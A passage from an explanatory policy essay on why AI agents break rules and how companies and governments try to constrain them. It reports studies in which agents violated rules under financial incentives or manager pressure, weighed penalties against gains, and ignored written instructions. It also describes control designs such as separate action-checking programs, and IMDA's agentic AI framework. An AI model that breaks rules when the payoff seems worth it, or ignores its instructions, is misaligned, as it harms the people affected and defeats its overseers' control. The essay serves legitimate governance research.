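*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested twelve models under identical conditions, and their compliance rates differed by as much as 46 percentage points. Financial incentives and pressure from managers both led to many violations. Stating the penalty for a violation could backfire, because some agents then weighed the penalty against the benefit, much as the simple model of deterrence predicts. Neither benchmark scores nor developers' descriptions of their training predicted which models would comply.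 A company or regulator therefore has to test each model's compliance directly and can't rely on putting the rule in the agent's instructions. The size of the gap also suggests that developers can make models much more compliant than the worst ones tested.

AI agents' ignorance of the law is probably not the main problem. In *Judge AI* (2026), a language model decided cases that human judges had decided in earlier experiments and applied precedent more accurately than they did. Its decisions closely resembled those of students, who followed the rules more rigidly than the judges did.

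That rigidity matters because many laws need judgment. What counts as "reasonable" care by a company, for example, depends on the situation. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) adds that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as speed limits. Agents that obeyed every rule exactly could apply some rules more strictly than legislators ever expected. Developers would also have to decide whether an agent follows a law's wording or its purpose, and millions of copies would then apply the same choice. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single judge's ruling could change how all those copies behave.

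One reply is to require strict obedience only to a few serious laws, such as those against fraud, hacking and price fixing, and to send unclear cases to a person. This would have stopped much of the worst conduct in Vending-Bench without requiring the agent to interpret every local regulation. It wouldn't prevent legal harm, such as when the agents of 300 manufacturers doubled their orders for bearings. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when people take them but harmful at an AI system's speed or scale.

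Testing could also favour large developers that can afford it, a concern noted in Lawfare. Governments could reduce the cost by publishing free tests and exempting low-risk agents.

A dishonest company is a harder problem, because it can choose a less scrupulous model or retrain one. *Law at the Speed of AI*, the November 2026 proposal by Blycha and colleagues, therefore keeps the agent separate from the program that checks each of its actions. That program can allow an action, block it, or refer the decision to a person or to another system the parties have chosen. It can learn to tighten the agent's limits, but only the responsible person can loosen them. When two companies' agents trade, each side's program also checks the other agent's authority, so a company that disabled its own program would still be checked by its partner's.

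This works best for clear terms, such as a $5,000 limit on payments. For a term like "reasonable care", the system has to interpret the words, which brings back the problem of judgment. Honest partners also can't stop two companies that have both disabled their checks. Blycha and colleagues were still running simulations in November 2026 to test whether the system reduces harm.

### What authorities have adopted

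Singapore has gone furthest in writing guidance specifically for companies that use AI agents. Its digital development minister, Josephine Teo, launched IMDA's framework in Davos on 22 January 2026, according to her ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). IMDA published a revised version in May after more than 60 companies commented. Besides IDs and logs, IMDA recommends human approval for actions that are risky or hard to undo, testing before launch and a gradual rollout. It also prefers hard limits on what an agent can access over written instructions, which agents can ignore.

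Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that the framework is voluntary, though companies remain legally responsible for what their agents do. Much of the framework's advice would prevent harm, but only if companies choose to follow it.

The evidence so far consists mostly of case studies from the organisations themselves. Dayos replaced its IT ticket system with an agent in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees, but that doesn't show whether the agent makes fewer mistakes than the old system. GovTech, the government's technology agency, first gave coding agents only to its own staff and kept them away from critical systems. It then let agents run some commands in an isolated environment, because constant approval requests burdened the people who had to answer them. These cases are useful, but nobody has yet compared how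 often agents cause harm at companies that follow the framework and at companies that don't.

Other governments have done less on agents specifically. Australia's industry department commissioned a report on the risks of agents that work across several organisations, which came out in August 2026. The European Union's rule requiring logs for high-risk systems doesn't apply yet.
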